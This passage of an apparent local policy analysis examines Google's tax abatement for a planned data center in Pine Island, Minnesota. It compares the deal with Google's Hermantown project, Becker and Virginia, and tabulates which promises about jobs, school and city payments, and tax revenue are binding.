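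The Minnesota Star Tribune reported that Google lobbied on state tax breaks before announcing the data center. The industry lost its electricity exemption but kept its equipment exemption, which is probably worth more. Google's influence on this outcome is hard to judge because other companies wanted the same tax breaks.

Amazon suspended a data center in Becker after state leaders announced cuts to the tax breaks, which is some evidence that tax breaks affect where companies build. But regulators had also told Amazon to prove that it needed 250 backup diesel generators there, so taxes may not have been the only reason.

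### Would Google build without the abatement?

Google's other Minnesota project, in Hermantown, gives good reason to doubt the companies' claim that they need Pine Island's help. Google asked for an $80 million abatement there and offered a package worth more than that in return.

| | Pine Island | Hermantown, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tax abatement | $36.6 million | $80 million |
| Infrastructure | More than $20 million | $130 million |
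| School payments | $24.2 million over 28 years | $40 million over 28 years |
| City payments | $3.3 million over 28 years | $4.5 million over 20 years |

The Hermantown payments come from the City of Hermantown's *Development Agreement & Tax Abatement Agreement* (2026). Resident Allison Hafften told MPR News (2026) that $80 million was "pocket lint" to Google and that the city didn't need to offer it. City officials replied that other communities would offer incentives if Hermantown did not.

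Hafften was largely right. Google dropped its request for the tax abatement in October, and Wicklund (2026) wrote in *City Responds to Google Announcement Regarding Tax Abatement Agreement* that the city was pleased the company had listened to the community. Google also scaled down the project, and the council unanimously approved the project on 30 October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google data center wins approval in Minnesota after protests delay council vote*.

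Google also told a local news site in Oregon that it would seek no new tax incentives for a data center it is rebuilding in The Dalles (Columbia Community Connection, *Google says new 77,000-square-foot data center will receive no new tax incentives*). This is weaker evidence because Google has operated there since 2006 and would find it costly to move.

Pine Island's abatement, worth about $22 million today, is also only 3 percent of the $700 million that the first stage alone would cost. A tax break that small could decide between two nearly identical sites, but Pine Island already had the advantage of a large substation across the highway, so the city could probably have kept more of the tax.

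The city can't easily take back the tax abatement now, because under the resolution the council may change it only if the developer and the operator consent. Mayor-elect Mark Lang and the new council could still ask Google to give it up, as the company did in Hermantown.

### What other places have received

Virginia has the country's largest concentration of data centers. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), by the state legislature's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, found that a typical 250,000-square-foot data center employs about 50 people full time, about half of them contractors. Google's first building in Pine Island would be about that size. Fifty jobs would exceed the 38 the city requires but would be only half the number promised, although the planned office building could add some.

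The commission also found that data centers supplied from less than 1 percent to 31 percent of local revenue in five established markets. Pine Island is unlikely to match the top of that range, because Virginia's local governments tax the computers as well as the buildings, while Minnesota exempts most business equipment from property tax.

Because Pine Island is small, the tax revenue would help it more than it would help a larger place, but the jobs would help it less. Even $1 million a year would be $250 per resident, while the same amount would hardly matter in a suburban county of several hundred thousand people. A large county also has more of the contractors, shops and housing that keep wages in the area, and Pine Island would lose much of that spending to Rochester.

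Becker, Minnesota, shows the risk of counting a data center's benefits before it is built. Google predicted about 2,300 construction jobs and at least 50 permanent ones there, according to MPR News' *Wind energy tax breaks sought to bring Google to Becker Minnesota* (2019). It sought up to $15 million in tax relief over 20 years, or $300,000 per permanent job, according to Patriot News' *Google Seeking Tax Breaks*. The jobs never came, but the public did not pay for them either. Patriot News later described a data center developer, unnamed but matching Google's project, that had never bought the land or signed the county's tax abatement agreement.

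### Which promises are binding

The council authorized the mayor and city administrator to sign the agreement with minor revisions, so some terms may differ from the January draft.

| Promise | How firm it is |
|---|---|
| 38 jobs at the first stage | A condition of the rebates. If the operator misses it, future rebates stop, but it keeps those it has already received. |
| About 100 permanent jobs | A forecast |
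| $700 million first stage | A term of the draft, but the companies don't have to build |
| Payments to the city | Required once the first building opens |
| Payments to the schools | Mostly required once the first building opens, but reduced if the state exemption ends |
| $25 million over 20 years for schools | An announcement. The draft requires slightly less money over a longer period. |
| Infrastructure | A public pledge, with a separate development agreement covering the project |
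| $131 million in property tax | A forecast. Google would owe tax by law, but the amount depends on assessments and tax rates. |

The operator can also end the agreement if it decides, "in its sole discretion", that the project is no longer viable. That would end both the rebates and the payments, so Google has a reason to continue while the rebates are large. It would have less reason once the rebates reached their cap or expired, because by then the payments to the city and schools would be rising toward $1.36 million a year.
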